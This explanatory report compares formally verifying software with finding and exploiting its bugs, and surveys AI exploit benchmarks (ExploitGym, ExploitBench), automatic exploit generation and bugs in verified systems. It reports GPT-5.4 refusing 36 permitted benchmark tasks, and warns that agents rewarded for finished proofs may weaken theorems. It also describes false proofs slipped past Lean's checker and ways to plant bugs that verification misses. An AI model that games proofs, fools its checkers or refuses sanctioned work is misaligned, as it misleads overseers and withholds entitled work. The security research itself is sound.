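In the projects containing the contest bugs and a second set of 24 recent vulnerabilities, Code-Augur with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 117 bugs, including many not on either list. Claude Code found 80 with the same model, and Atlantis, which failed to run on two of the projects, found 65. Code-Augur's whole advantage over Claude Code came from unlisted bugs, since it found 41 of the 63 listed ones and Claude Code found 42.

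Broken assertions led to 45 of Code-Augur's 117 bugs. Code review led to 54, and the fuzzer found the other 18 without breaking an assertion. Writing assertions therefore helped a good deal, but reading the code and testing suspicions found more bugs and cost less. An audit cost about $45 with Code-Augur and $16 with Claude Code, which found nearly twice as many bugs per dollar.

Results with a weaker model hint that these abilities can vary separately. When Luo and colleagues replaced Claude with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the number of bugs found by code review in the second set fell only from 25 to 23, while the number found through broken assertions fell from 24 to 13. DeepSeek had trouble sustaining the longer task of writing and refining invariants. Verification also requires this, so a model could be nearly as good as Claude at finding bugs by reading code and still be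 much worse at verification. But this is one comparison on one set of programs, and the researchers did not ask either model to prove anything.

Code-Augur also found 22 new vulnerabilities in seven open-source projects, and maintainers have confirmed or fixed 16 of them. In gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers, it added an assertion that the number of visible satellites never exceeds 184, the size of the array that stores them. A crafted packet could set the number to 256. The developers' first fix for a crash of this sort limited one loop that read the array. That stopped the crash but left the bad number in place for other functions, so the assertion would still have failed. They later limited the number in about ten of the drivers that set it. Then an input broke the assertion because the limit was too low. One make of receiver can report 230 satellites, so the developers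 enlarged the array.

*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a related agent that infers general properties code should have and tests them on many generated inputs. For example, one property might be that decoding an encoded message gives back the original. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most popular Python libraries.

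These systems suggest that bug finding and verification both require stating what should hold, at least for logic bugs. This overlap matters less for memory errors, because the detector supplies the rule. The statements can also meet a much lower standard in bug finding. For example, a fuzzer could usefully try to violate the assertion "i never equals 70", even though that fact was useless as an invariant for the copying loop. A bug finder can also start from a rule that turns out to be too strict, as in gpsd, and learn something when it fails.

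### Seven bugs in a cryptography library

Cryptographic code can run without errors and still be insecure, so a bug finder has to know what the mathematics should achieve. *AI meets Cryptography 1*, from the security company zkSecurity, describes seven bugs that the company's AI tools found in CIRCL, an experimental cryptographic library from the internet company Cloudflare. Claude Opus 4.6 found five and GPT-5.3 found one, both with written guidance from zkSecurity's experts. zkSecurity's audit agent, zkao, found the seventh. Cloudflare has fixed all seven.

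The seventh was the most serious. It affected a scheme that encrypts a message under a policy, such as "works in the US and belongs to the finance department". For each "and", the scheme should split a secret into two parts, so that neither is enough alone. The code gave one side the whole secret and the other side zero. The two parts still added up to the secret, so authorized users could read their messages and a test of normal use would have passed. But the library wraps every policy in an outer "and", and every user's key meets the condition on the side that received the whole secret, so any user could read any message.

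zkSecurity reports that many language models would notice the odd line but dismiss it as untidy code. Noticing it takes little understanding of the scheme, whereas seeing that it gives everyone access takes a lot.

The AI tools often misjudged how serious a bug was, rating four of the seven as more severe than Cloudflare did and one as less severe. Cloudflare's ratings aren't a perfect standard, because they partly reflect whether its own services use the code. In the same project, zkSecurity scanned more than 200 cryptographic libraries and collected over a thousand candidate bugs. Its experts check each candidate before reporting it, which is now the slowest part of the work.

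### How far partial understanding goes

According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE claims that some small open models recognize several of the bugs Anthropic used to show off Claude Mythos Preview. However, recognizing a bug is easier than finding it in a large codebase. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog I've done some things, describes nine bugs that Mythos had found. Several models could identify each bug when the developer who wrote the post pointed them to it and told them what to look for. The benchmark built from these bugs tests whether models can find and describe them without that help.

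AISLE's claim is still relevant to attackers, who can run a cheap model on every function in a program and test whatever it flags. For this to work, small models would have to flag the faulty functions without flagging most of the others, and their ability to recognize known bugs does not show that they can.

Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a data-transfer library that people and AI tools had already searched many times, and it raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. Those systems may have found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could find, but this result can't be used to estimate how many bugs remain that none of them can find.

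Bug finders can afford this uncertainty, because one convincing failure is a complete result. Another of the CIRCL bugs illustrates how much less they need to know. It was in code for splitting a signing key among n people so that a large enough group can sign together. When the group combines its contributions, the code has to calculate

δ × num / den,

where δ is n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), and num and den depend on who is in the group. The code divided num by den first, dropped the remainder, and only then multiplied by δ.

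Suppose people 1, 3 and 5 in a group of five want to sign. For person 1, δ is 120, num is (0 − 3)(0 − 5) = 15, and den is (1 − 3)(1 − 5) = 8. The correct result is 120 × 15 / 8 = 225. The faulty code rounds 15 / 8 down to 1 and gets 120, which is enough to establish the bug.

The repaired code multiplies before it divides. A proof that it is correct must show that the division never leaves a remainder, for any number of people and any set of signers. For person j, the factors of den are different nonzero whole numbers from j − n to j − 1. Their product therefore divides (j − 1)! × (n − j)!, which in turn divides n!. This argument is short, but a bug finder doesn't need it, and a full proof of the library would need a great many like it.

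Small gaps in ability therefore matter more to a verifier. If a program has 20 bugs and an AI has an independent 10% chance of finding each one, it will find at least one 88% of the time. If a correct program has 1,000 proof obligations and an AI has an independent 99% chance of proving each one, it will prove them all only about once in 23,000 attempts. Retrying the failed proofs solves the problem if the AI was unlucky, but not if a few of them need an idea that it never has. An AI can be useful to an attacker long before it can verify the same program.

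## How much more does an exploit take than a bug?

A crash usually gets an attacker nothing beyond stopping the program. To read private files or run commands, the attacker has to make the program keep running after the failure and do something its developers never intended. That often takes far more work than causing the failure.

Some bugs give an attacker no control over the program. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that copies 12 bytes into a 10-byte buffer. A modern compiler would set aside 16 bytes for the buffer, so the two extra bytes would land in unused space. Someone who reads only the source code can find this bug but can't tell that it is harmless.

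Sometimes a crash is all an attacker wants. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old bug that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely, and repeated crashes could keep a service offline.

An attacker who wants more than a crash also has to get past protections that are separate from the bug. Many programs load at random places in memory, so the attacker doesn't know where their code and data are. Some programs check a secret value that an overflow would overwrite, and stop if it has changed. Browsers run code from websites in a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits the damage from a bug. An exploit may need one bug to corrupt memory and another to get out of the sandbox.

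### Programming an unintended machine

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) gives a general account of what an exploit is. A developer has in mind a machine with certain states and ways to move between them. The program imitates that machine on a computer whose memory can hold far more combinations of values than the intended machine has states. Most of these combinations mean nothing to the developer, and Dullien calls them weird states.

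A bug can put the computer into a weird state, in which the program's ordinary code keeps running on values it was never meant to handle. Each new input still has an effect, though it may not be the one the developer planned. An attacker can therefore treat inputs as instructions for an accidental computer, which Dullien calls a weird machine. An exploit is a program for this machine that breaks a security property.

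Dullien's example is a small imaginary server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under its own password. When someone sends a correct password, the server returns the secret and deletes the entry. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, which allows about 4.3 billion possibilities, and the server counts as secure if nobody can do better than guessing. The attacker can also change a single bit of the server's memory, once.

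One version of the server keeps its entries in a linked list. Each entry holds a password, a secret and the position of the next entry. The attacker stores a few entries of their own around the victim's, then changes one bit so that one of the positions is too high by one. The server then reads the next entry from the wrong place and treats one of the attacker's secrets as a password. When the attacker sends that secret as the password, the server deletes the misread entry, which overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the victim's secret. Every message has the normal format, and the server handles each one with its normal code.

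The other version does the same job but keeps passwords and secrets in a plain table, with no positions to corrupt. Dullien proves that this version, unlike the first, is not exploitable by the same attacker. An attacker who changes one bit of the table gains no more than they could by sending 10,000 extra messages, and 10,000 extra guesses have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of finding a given password.

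So a proof can show that a fault is harmless, as well as that a program has no fault. Proving a fault harmless is extremely hard for large programs, because someone has to show that no sequence of inputs to an unfamiliar machine does any damage. Dullien notes that even experts often misjudge whether a fault is harmless. Many of them thought attackers could do nothing useful with a bug in the Apache web server that involved copying a "negative" number of bytes, until someone exploited it. The faulty length check discussed earlier, which tries to copy at least 65,528 bytes into a space for 64, also looks as if it could only crash the server, but the Apache case is a good reason not to rely on that.

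### Asking a solver for an exploit

Formal tools can search for exploits as well as for bugs. Avgerinos and colleagues built a system, also called AEG, that treats the task as a verification problem with an unusual goal, which is to show that a program is exploitable. It looks for an input x that satisfies

Bug(x) and Exploit(x).

Bug(x) means that input x makes the program follow an execution path that breaks memory safety. Exploit(x) means that the program then runs instructions the attacker chose. An input that only crashes the program satisfies Bug(x) but not Exploit(x).

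AEG first explores paths through the source code until a solver finds an input that breaks memory safety. It runs the compiled program on that input to get the memory layout, which the source code doesn't show. It then adds the conditions for taking control of the program to the solver's formula and calls the solver again. If the solver finds a solution, AEG runs the program on it to check that the exploit works; otherwise it moves on to the next bug.

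The system produced 16 working exploits for 14 open-source programs, in just under two minutes each on average. Two of the exploits used bugs that nobody had reported. Avgerinos and colleagues point out that their method benefits directly from any advance in formal verification. So with tools of this kind, a better solver helps people prove programs correct, find bugs and write exploits.

Unlike a proof of safety, AEG's search can skip inputs that are unlikely to lead to an exploit, such as those too short to overflow any buffer. Without these shortcuts, KLEE, the program analyzer AEG is built on, found only one of the bugs AEG exploited.

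AEG also had serious limits. It needed the source code, handled only two kinds of bug, and didn't try to bypass standard protections such as random memory placement. For six of the 16 exploits, a person had to supply part of the input. Heelan, in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, recalls developing a similar method in 2009 and says that it works on some poorly protected devices but isn't a reasonable way to produce real-world exploits. Modern exploits often have several stages, which someone has to plan before there is a formula to give to a solver. Language models can attempt that planning, which is one reason they have gone much further than AEG.

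### Many crashes, few exploits

In early 2026, some AI models were good at crashing programs but almost unable to exploit them. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and grades the worst crash a model can cause in each on a five-tier severity scale. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 is a complete hijack, in which the attacker decides what the program executes next.

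Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100, but each caused only one crash at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the lowest two tiers, more than twice as many as either older model, and a handful in tiers 3 and 4. The larger change was at the top of the scale, where Mythos Preview completely hijacked ten programs and the older models had hijacked none.

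This test mixes two abilities, because a model has to find a bug before it can exploit it. An experiment on the Firefox browser separates them better. Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. Opus 4.6 had already found the bugs, so its difficulty must have been in exploiting them.

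Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview also crashed the system with 18 of 21 Windows kernel bugs but built only eight distinct exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. It also found a way for a program inside a virtual machine to corrupt the host computer's memory, but could not turn this into a working exploit. These failures may not all reflect a lack of skill, since nobody knows how many of the bugs are exploitable.

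Epoch AI combined around 15 benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploit development, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. For discovery, it had to rely on the number of vulnerabilities that organizations reported. Across 21 organizations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise could be due to the model's arrival, or to Anthropic giving organizations up to $100 million in credits to search their code. There is therefore much better evidence that exploitation jumped than that discovery didn't.

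### What the benchmarks measure

Three public benchmarks cover different steps from a bug to an attack, and in all three the model starts with information about the bug. CyberGym contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities. The model gets a description of one and has to write an input that crashes the faulty version of the program but not the repaired version.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym stops, giving a model an input that already triggers a bug and two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs code without permission. To prove success, the model must retrieve a secret that only such code could read. The 898 bugs come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8.

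Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are much closer on CyberGym than on ExploitGym. Epoch AI reports that Opus 4.6 scored 74% on CyberGym, and Tech Jack Solutions reports 83.1% for Mythos Preview. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 bugs and Mythos Preview on 157. Part of the contrast arises because CyberGym is nearly too easy for recent models, which leaves a better model little room to score higher. But the ExploitGym gap is also so wide because Opus 4.6 failed at nearly everything on that test.

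Lee and Brumley (2026) show in *ExploitBench* where each model gets stuck. They gave models 41 known V8 bugs and the patches that fix them, left the usual protections on, and checked automatically for 16 separate achievements. For some of the models, the table shows the number of bugs on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the bug | Gained some control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
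|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 bugs without gaining control through any of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered fewer bugs than GPT-5.5 but gained some control with more of them, so the order of the models changes from one stage to the next. The weaker models often stopped with plenty of their allowance of 300 turns left, which suggests that they had run out of ideas before they ran out of time. (GPT-5.5 did run code of its choice on one bug when Lee and Brumley let it use OpenAI's own coding tool.)

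A model can score low for reasons other than a lack of skill. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on only seven bugs, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, because it often decided early that a bug was not exploitable and gave up. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks on safety grounds.

Standard protections make bugs much harder to exploit. ExploitGym's main results are for programs with these protections switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched them on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. In one case, GPT-5.4 started from an input that crashed a special test version of V8 but produced only an ordinary error message in the normal version. It turned this into full control of the program with the protections off, but could not do so with them on.

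ExploitGym also gives some evidence that exploitation and discovery are hard to separate. A model that can exploit bugs well has a strong reason to look for better ones. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret on 226 tasks, but on 69 of them it used a different bug from the one it was given. GPT-5.5 did this on 90 of its 210 successes. Usually the model found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the original one. In a few cases, it concluded that the original bug was useless and searched the program for another.

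Scores have since risen quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber reached 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Mythos Preview's 157 successes were 17.5%, but OpenAI may have allowed its models more time. Mythos Preview kept finding exploits well after the two-hour limit when the researchers let it continue. ExploitGym's developers estimate that only 60–70% of the bugs are exploitable even without protections, so 48.5% may already be about three quarters of the possible total. On ExploitBench, Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* gives OpenAI's figures as 78% for Claude Mythos 5, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These ExploitBench percentages use a different measure from the counts in the table.

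The gap between crashing a program and exploiting it was therefore real, but it may have been a stage that models pass through. Opus 4.6 shows that a model can be good at finding bugs and poor at exploiting them, but not that a developer could keep a model that way while improving its other skills.

### Attacking a whole network

The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whole attacks instead of single exploits. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

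Opus 4.6 got halfway through this attack, although it could hardly write exploits for browsers or kernels. Many of the steps must have needed other abilities, such as choosing which machine to try next. A model that lost its skill at memory exploits could therefore still do a good deal of harm on a poorly defended network.

The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial site, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. The version that Anthropic released to its partners later completed it in three of ten attempts.

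Proof work doesn't obviously train a model to attack networks. A prover has the code and the specification, and the proof checker reports every mistake. An attacker has to discover what is on the network and may get only one chance at some steps. After testing Mythos Preview, the security company XBOW similarly reported that access to a running system often matters more than access to source code, because many vulnerabilities come from the system's configuration, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

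The general ability to keep a long task going probably does carry over from verification to exploitation. With a six-hour limit on ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits at the end. Long proofs, like the one for liblzma, also need sustained work, so training a model to finish them could make it a more persistent attacker, even if it learned nothing about exploits.

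### What defenders do with exploits

Besides checking patches, defenders use working exploits to prove that a bug is real and to show how much damage it could do. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's skill at exploits partly explains why it raises fewer false alarms than earlier models. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both used the model and found that it could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix.

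OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system that repairs Linux by looking for vulnerabilities, trying to exploit them and writing patches. In one run, it confirmed and patched 948 bugs that let an ordinary user gain greater control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per bug. GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for those 948. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited only 166 with the same tools. Bot Mutiny also reports that GPT-6 Cyber showed 30 known Firefox bugs to be more serious than people had thought.

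Defenders don't need an exploit to confirm a memory bug, because a crash under a memory-error detector is enough. They need exploits more when deciding which bugs to fix first. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, a later overview of the solver-based work, describes its purpose as identifying the bugs that matter for security so that developers can fix them before attackers find them. A project with thousands of crashes and a few maintainers has to choose, and Dullien's examples show that people judge severity poorly by eye. However, a failed exploit attempt is weak evidence that a bug is safe to leave, because a better attacker may succeed.

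Exploits are also an incomplete test of a patch. Even if an exploit stops working after the patch, a slightly different one might still work. AEG produced 3,265 different exploits within an hour for a single bug in iwconfig, a Linux tool for wireless settings. A proof that the patched code never writes outside its buffer rules out all of them, and a prover could supply that proof without being able to write an exploit.

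## What can still go wrong in verified code?

A proof rules out an attack only if the real machine behaves as the proof assumes. Proving software correct means reasoning within a model of the program, but an attacker can look for places where the machine differs from that model. This is the strongest reason to think that proving software correct and breaking it are different skills.

### What a proof leaves out

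The trusted base of a proof is everything the proof assumes to be right. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* lists what users of one body of verified cryptographic code still have to trust: the verification framework, two compilers, and any system libraries or unverified code that the cryptography depends on. Extra work can shrink the trusted base but not remove it. For example, Claude's proofs for the OSS-Fuzz libraries don't depend on the C compiler, but they depend on models of Linux and the processor.

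A program can also meet its specification and still be insecure, because the specification leaves out a property that matters for security. Suppose a server protects an account with a 16-byte secret. It compares each guess with the secret one byte at a time and stops at the first difference. The specification requires only that the server accept a guess if and only if all 16 bytes match, and it is easy to prove that the server does this. But the server takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first byte is right. An attacker who can measure the delay tries all 256 values for the first byte, keeps the slowest, and moves on to the second. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 different guesses, though the attacker may have to repeat each one many times to measure the delay accurately. Without timing information, the attacker could need up to 256^16 guesses, or about 3 × 10^38.

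The proof contains no mistake, because the specification doesn't mention time. For cryptographic code, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes the remedy of specifying constant-time execution, which means that no branch or memory access pattern may depend on the secret. The server's comparison fails that specification. Verifiers can therefore extend the model to cover a known gap, as Dullien did for a flipped bit of memory. The model still leaves out gaps that nobody has thought of, and an attacker may need only one of them.

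### The compression library

zlib is a compression library written in C and embedded in a great deal of other software. In an experiment at the organization that develops Lean, Claude rewrote it in Lean with little human guidance and proved theorems about the result. De Moura, who is Lean's chief architect, gives the main theorem. For any data smaller than 1 GB and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

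The size limit has nothing to do with the zlib format. Claude chose it because it was enough to finish the proof.

The theorem means that data compressed and then decompressed by the library comes back unchanged. It doesn't cover compressed files from other sources, such as one an attacker designed to trigger a bug. The theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that each returned their input unchanged, but those would fail the original library's tests, which Claude's version passed.

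*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes using another Claude agent to attack the library. Before the attack, kirancodes removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the original C code, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up early. The agent started 16 fuzzers, used several memory-error detectors, and wrote 48 files by hand to imitate known zlib vulnerabilities. In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times.

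The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as allocating memory. To store n bytes, the runtime allocated n + 24, with the extra 24 for a header. When n is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23, too few bytes even for the header. The runtime then read data from the file into that space. A 156-byte ZIP file that misstated the size of its contents could trigger the overflow. The faulty length check discussed earlier, which added 8 to a 16-bit number, has the same flaw.

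The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released until then. Lean (2026) published a fix on 14 April that turns the bad request into an out-of-memory error.

The agent also found that a ZIP file whose header falsely listed a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The code that reads ZIP headers passed on that size without checking it, and nobody had proved anything about that code.

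A better prover working on the same theorem would not have found the overflow. In the theorem, data is a mathematical sequence of bytes that takes up no memory, so no step of the proof concerns allocation. An attempt to verify the allocation function would have failed quickly, because the proof requires n + 24 to stay below 2^64.

Claude worked on both sides, so this case is no evidence that the two skills belong in different models. The two agents differed more in which parts of the program they examined than in what they needed to know. The attacking agent found the overflow because it ran the whole program, including the runtime. Wraparound is a standard bug that anyone who verifies C code also has to understand.

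### Earlier bugs in verified systems

Researchers had found bugs at the edges of verified systems long before AI could write proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid programs.

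One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that much of it translates C correctly. Csmith exposed six bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, which processes the source code first. In one, a function compared −1 with a value that is always 0 or 1. The result should always have been that −1 is smaller, but CompCert's translation gave the opposite. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of PowerPC processors. The model omitted the 16-bit limit on one part of an instruction, so CompCert tried to store −44,432 there. The next tool in the chain rejected the number.

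Csmith mainly targets the middle of a compiler, where it found bugs in all the other compilers tested. CompCert's middle is verified, and Csmith found no bugs there in about six years of processor time. This is good evidence that the proof worked. After the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to cover some of the conversions that had gone wrong.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. They found 16:

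- 11 in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk;
- three in the verification tools;
- two in specifications.

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the servers use to stay in agreement, which the proofs covered. In a sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems, 12 reports concerned protocols. They don't compare the total numbers of bugs because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

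In Verdi, for example, spaces and line breaks separated one command from the next, but the connecting code didn't distinguish them from spaces and line breaks in a client's data. So a client could hide a second command inside the first, and the server would carry out both. The mistake happened before the commands reached the verified code, which processed them correctly.

Another Verdi bug was in code that a tool had generated from verified code. To list the requests that a slow server had missed, a function called itself once for each request. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the stack, a limited area of memory, and the program crashed. The proof established that the function's result would be correct, but it did not account for the stack's size.

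More recent projects have similar problems. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries with verified parts. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal.

### Where Rust's guarantee stops

The Rust compiler is also a kind of verifier for safe Rust, but it can't check the C code that a program calls. Programmers connect the two languages with a binding, a layer of Rust that should prevent safe code from breaking the C library's rules. If the binding doesn't enforce one of those rules, a program that the compiler accepts can still corrupt memory.

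The ssh2 binding has a function that returns a list of the ways a user can log in. The C library keeps this list in memory that it frees the next time a program calls the function. A program that calls the function twice and then prints the first list still compiles, but it reads memory the library has already freed.

*Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) describes AI agents that look for such gaps. An agent reads the code on both sides, works out a rule that the binding fails to enforce, and writes a program that breaks that rule. In 16 widely used Rust packages, the agents found 225 bugs that cause undefined behavior, which means the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program will do. A typical audit cost less than $50. Momeu and Sen have reported 83 of the bugs, of which maintainers have fixed 26 and rejected none.

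Most of these bugs would not help an attacker directly, because only a program that misuses the binding in a particular way triggers them, and an attacker usually can't choose how someone else's program calls it. Momeu and Sen warn that an unsound binding is not necessarily exploitable. But to find these bugs, the agent has to doubt a guarantee that ordinary Rust programmers rely on and look for exactly where it stops holding.

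### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving, so some proof engineers reject the idea that formal proof protects people from sloppy AI work. A careless definition can make a theorem trivially true, and the checker will still accept the proof. An AI that can't verify a complicated program may write a simpler version and prove that correct. The checker will accept this proof too, even though the bugs are in the complicated parts.

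Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI that had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean. The claim was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, although the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

AI-written specifications of real software can also fail to match it. Researchers asked Claude to specify how servers running Etcd, a database, stay in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the research paper on Raft, the method Etcd uses. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. Across the leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that rewarding an agent for completing proofs gives it an incentive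 to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug.

People make this kind of mistake without AI. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to remove its protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the program still passed verification. A client that asked the server to add 1 to a counter could then see it rise by 2. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew their specification did not cover repeated requests and had not meant it to. A user who read only that IronFleet was verified would probably have expected repeated requests to be covered.

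### Attacks on the proof checker

The trusted base also includes the proof checker. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its proof checker. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers' account that they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

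According to Lean (2026), the bug affected even the tool that the project recommends for checking untrusted proofs. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but it had recently had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Lean (2026) also reports that the project had fixed another bug in its checker less than a week earlier. Patrick Hulin had found that bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not affect the recommended tool.

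A false proof of this kind is an exploit, an input that makes a program break its security property. In this case, proving and attacking are very similar. The plan to accept proofs even from a hostile AI relies on a checker that rejects every false one, and an AI that is good at both proving and attacking could try to get a false proof past it.

The usual reply is that a small, explicit trusted base is still much easier to defend than a whole program. De Moura recommends a proof checker of a few thousand lines, with independent versions in other languages as cross-checks. Fonseca and colleagues explain that verified code can break a proved property only if the program contains a bug and the specification or the verification tools contain a matching one that hides it.

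Testers can also concentrate on the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs in specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools that were typically only a few hundred lines long. Their testing tools, aimed at these parts, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

This reply is convincing for the proof checker, as long as users look at what each proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a false proof that Lean accepted. Lean's command for listing a proof's assumptions gives a warning sign by showing that this proof used a shortcut that requires trusting the compiler as well as the proof checker.

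The reply is weaker for the runtime, the operating system and the hardware. A running program depends on these too, and together they are far larger than any proof checker. Attackers can also use a published list of assumptions to decide where to look.

### Does checking a specification take an attacker's suspicion?

Good verification requires someone to ask which bad programs would satisfy the specification. Attackers ask a similar question about what bad behavior a particular program allows. Someone who asks the first question about the compression theorem will quickly think of the two functions that do nothing, and then of the files the theorem doesn't cover.

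Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that partly automates the search for gaps in a specification. It damages a program at random, for instance by removing a statement, and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing something. In one IronFleet function, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts to disable the protection against repeated requests without failing verification, and in another it needed about 8,000. An AI that learned to choose such changes well would be learning how to plant a bug that verification misses. De Moura considers planted bugs a real danger because someone who tampers with an AI's training data could put subtle vulnerabilities into the code it writes.

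Other checks, such as the liblzma team's test of its model against the real decoder, require little suspicion from the tester. But such a test can't reveal a property that the model leaves out and the tester doesn't measure, such as how long the code takes to compare two values.

Some evidence suggests that current AI models look for some kinds of flaws and neglect others. In a separate experiment, Momeu and Sen had two models audit the same Rust binding 24 times. A third model judged only one of the 838 findings false. Without specific instructions, the agents looked for memory errors and wrong behavior but hardly ever examined the contracts of unsafe functions. No agent found a new flaw in a contract until the researchers told it to check contracts, and even then no audit found more than three. Verifiers depend heavily on these contracts because they are preconditions.

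The experiment covered only one binding, and the two models that graded the findings disagreed about how serious the contract flaws were. Still, it suggests that an AI can be good at finding memory errors without being good at checking a proof's assumptions. Training an AI to check those assumptions might not make it much better at finding ordinary memory errors, which these agents already found without help. But it would give the AI practice at noticing what a proof doesn't cover, the skill most needed to attack verified software.

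## Do the skills rise and fall together in trained models?

Newer AI models are better than older ones at nearly everything, including writing proofs, finding bugs and building exploits, so the fact that these skills improved together doesn't show that they are inseparable. A more useful test is to improve a model without training it on attacks. When companies have tried this, bug finding has still improved and exploitation has lagged, but their comparisons did not cover formal proofs.

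### Where Mythos Preview got its skill

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to carry out attacks. Carlini and colleagues describe its skill at them as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and add that the same improvements made the model better at patching vulnerabilities. If they are right, training a model to program better, and perhaps to write better proofs, will also make it better at attacks, even if the developer doesn't intend this.

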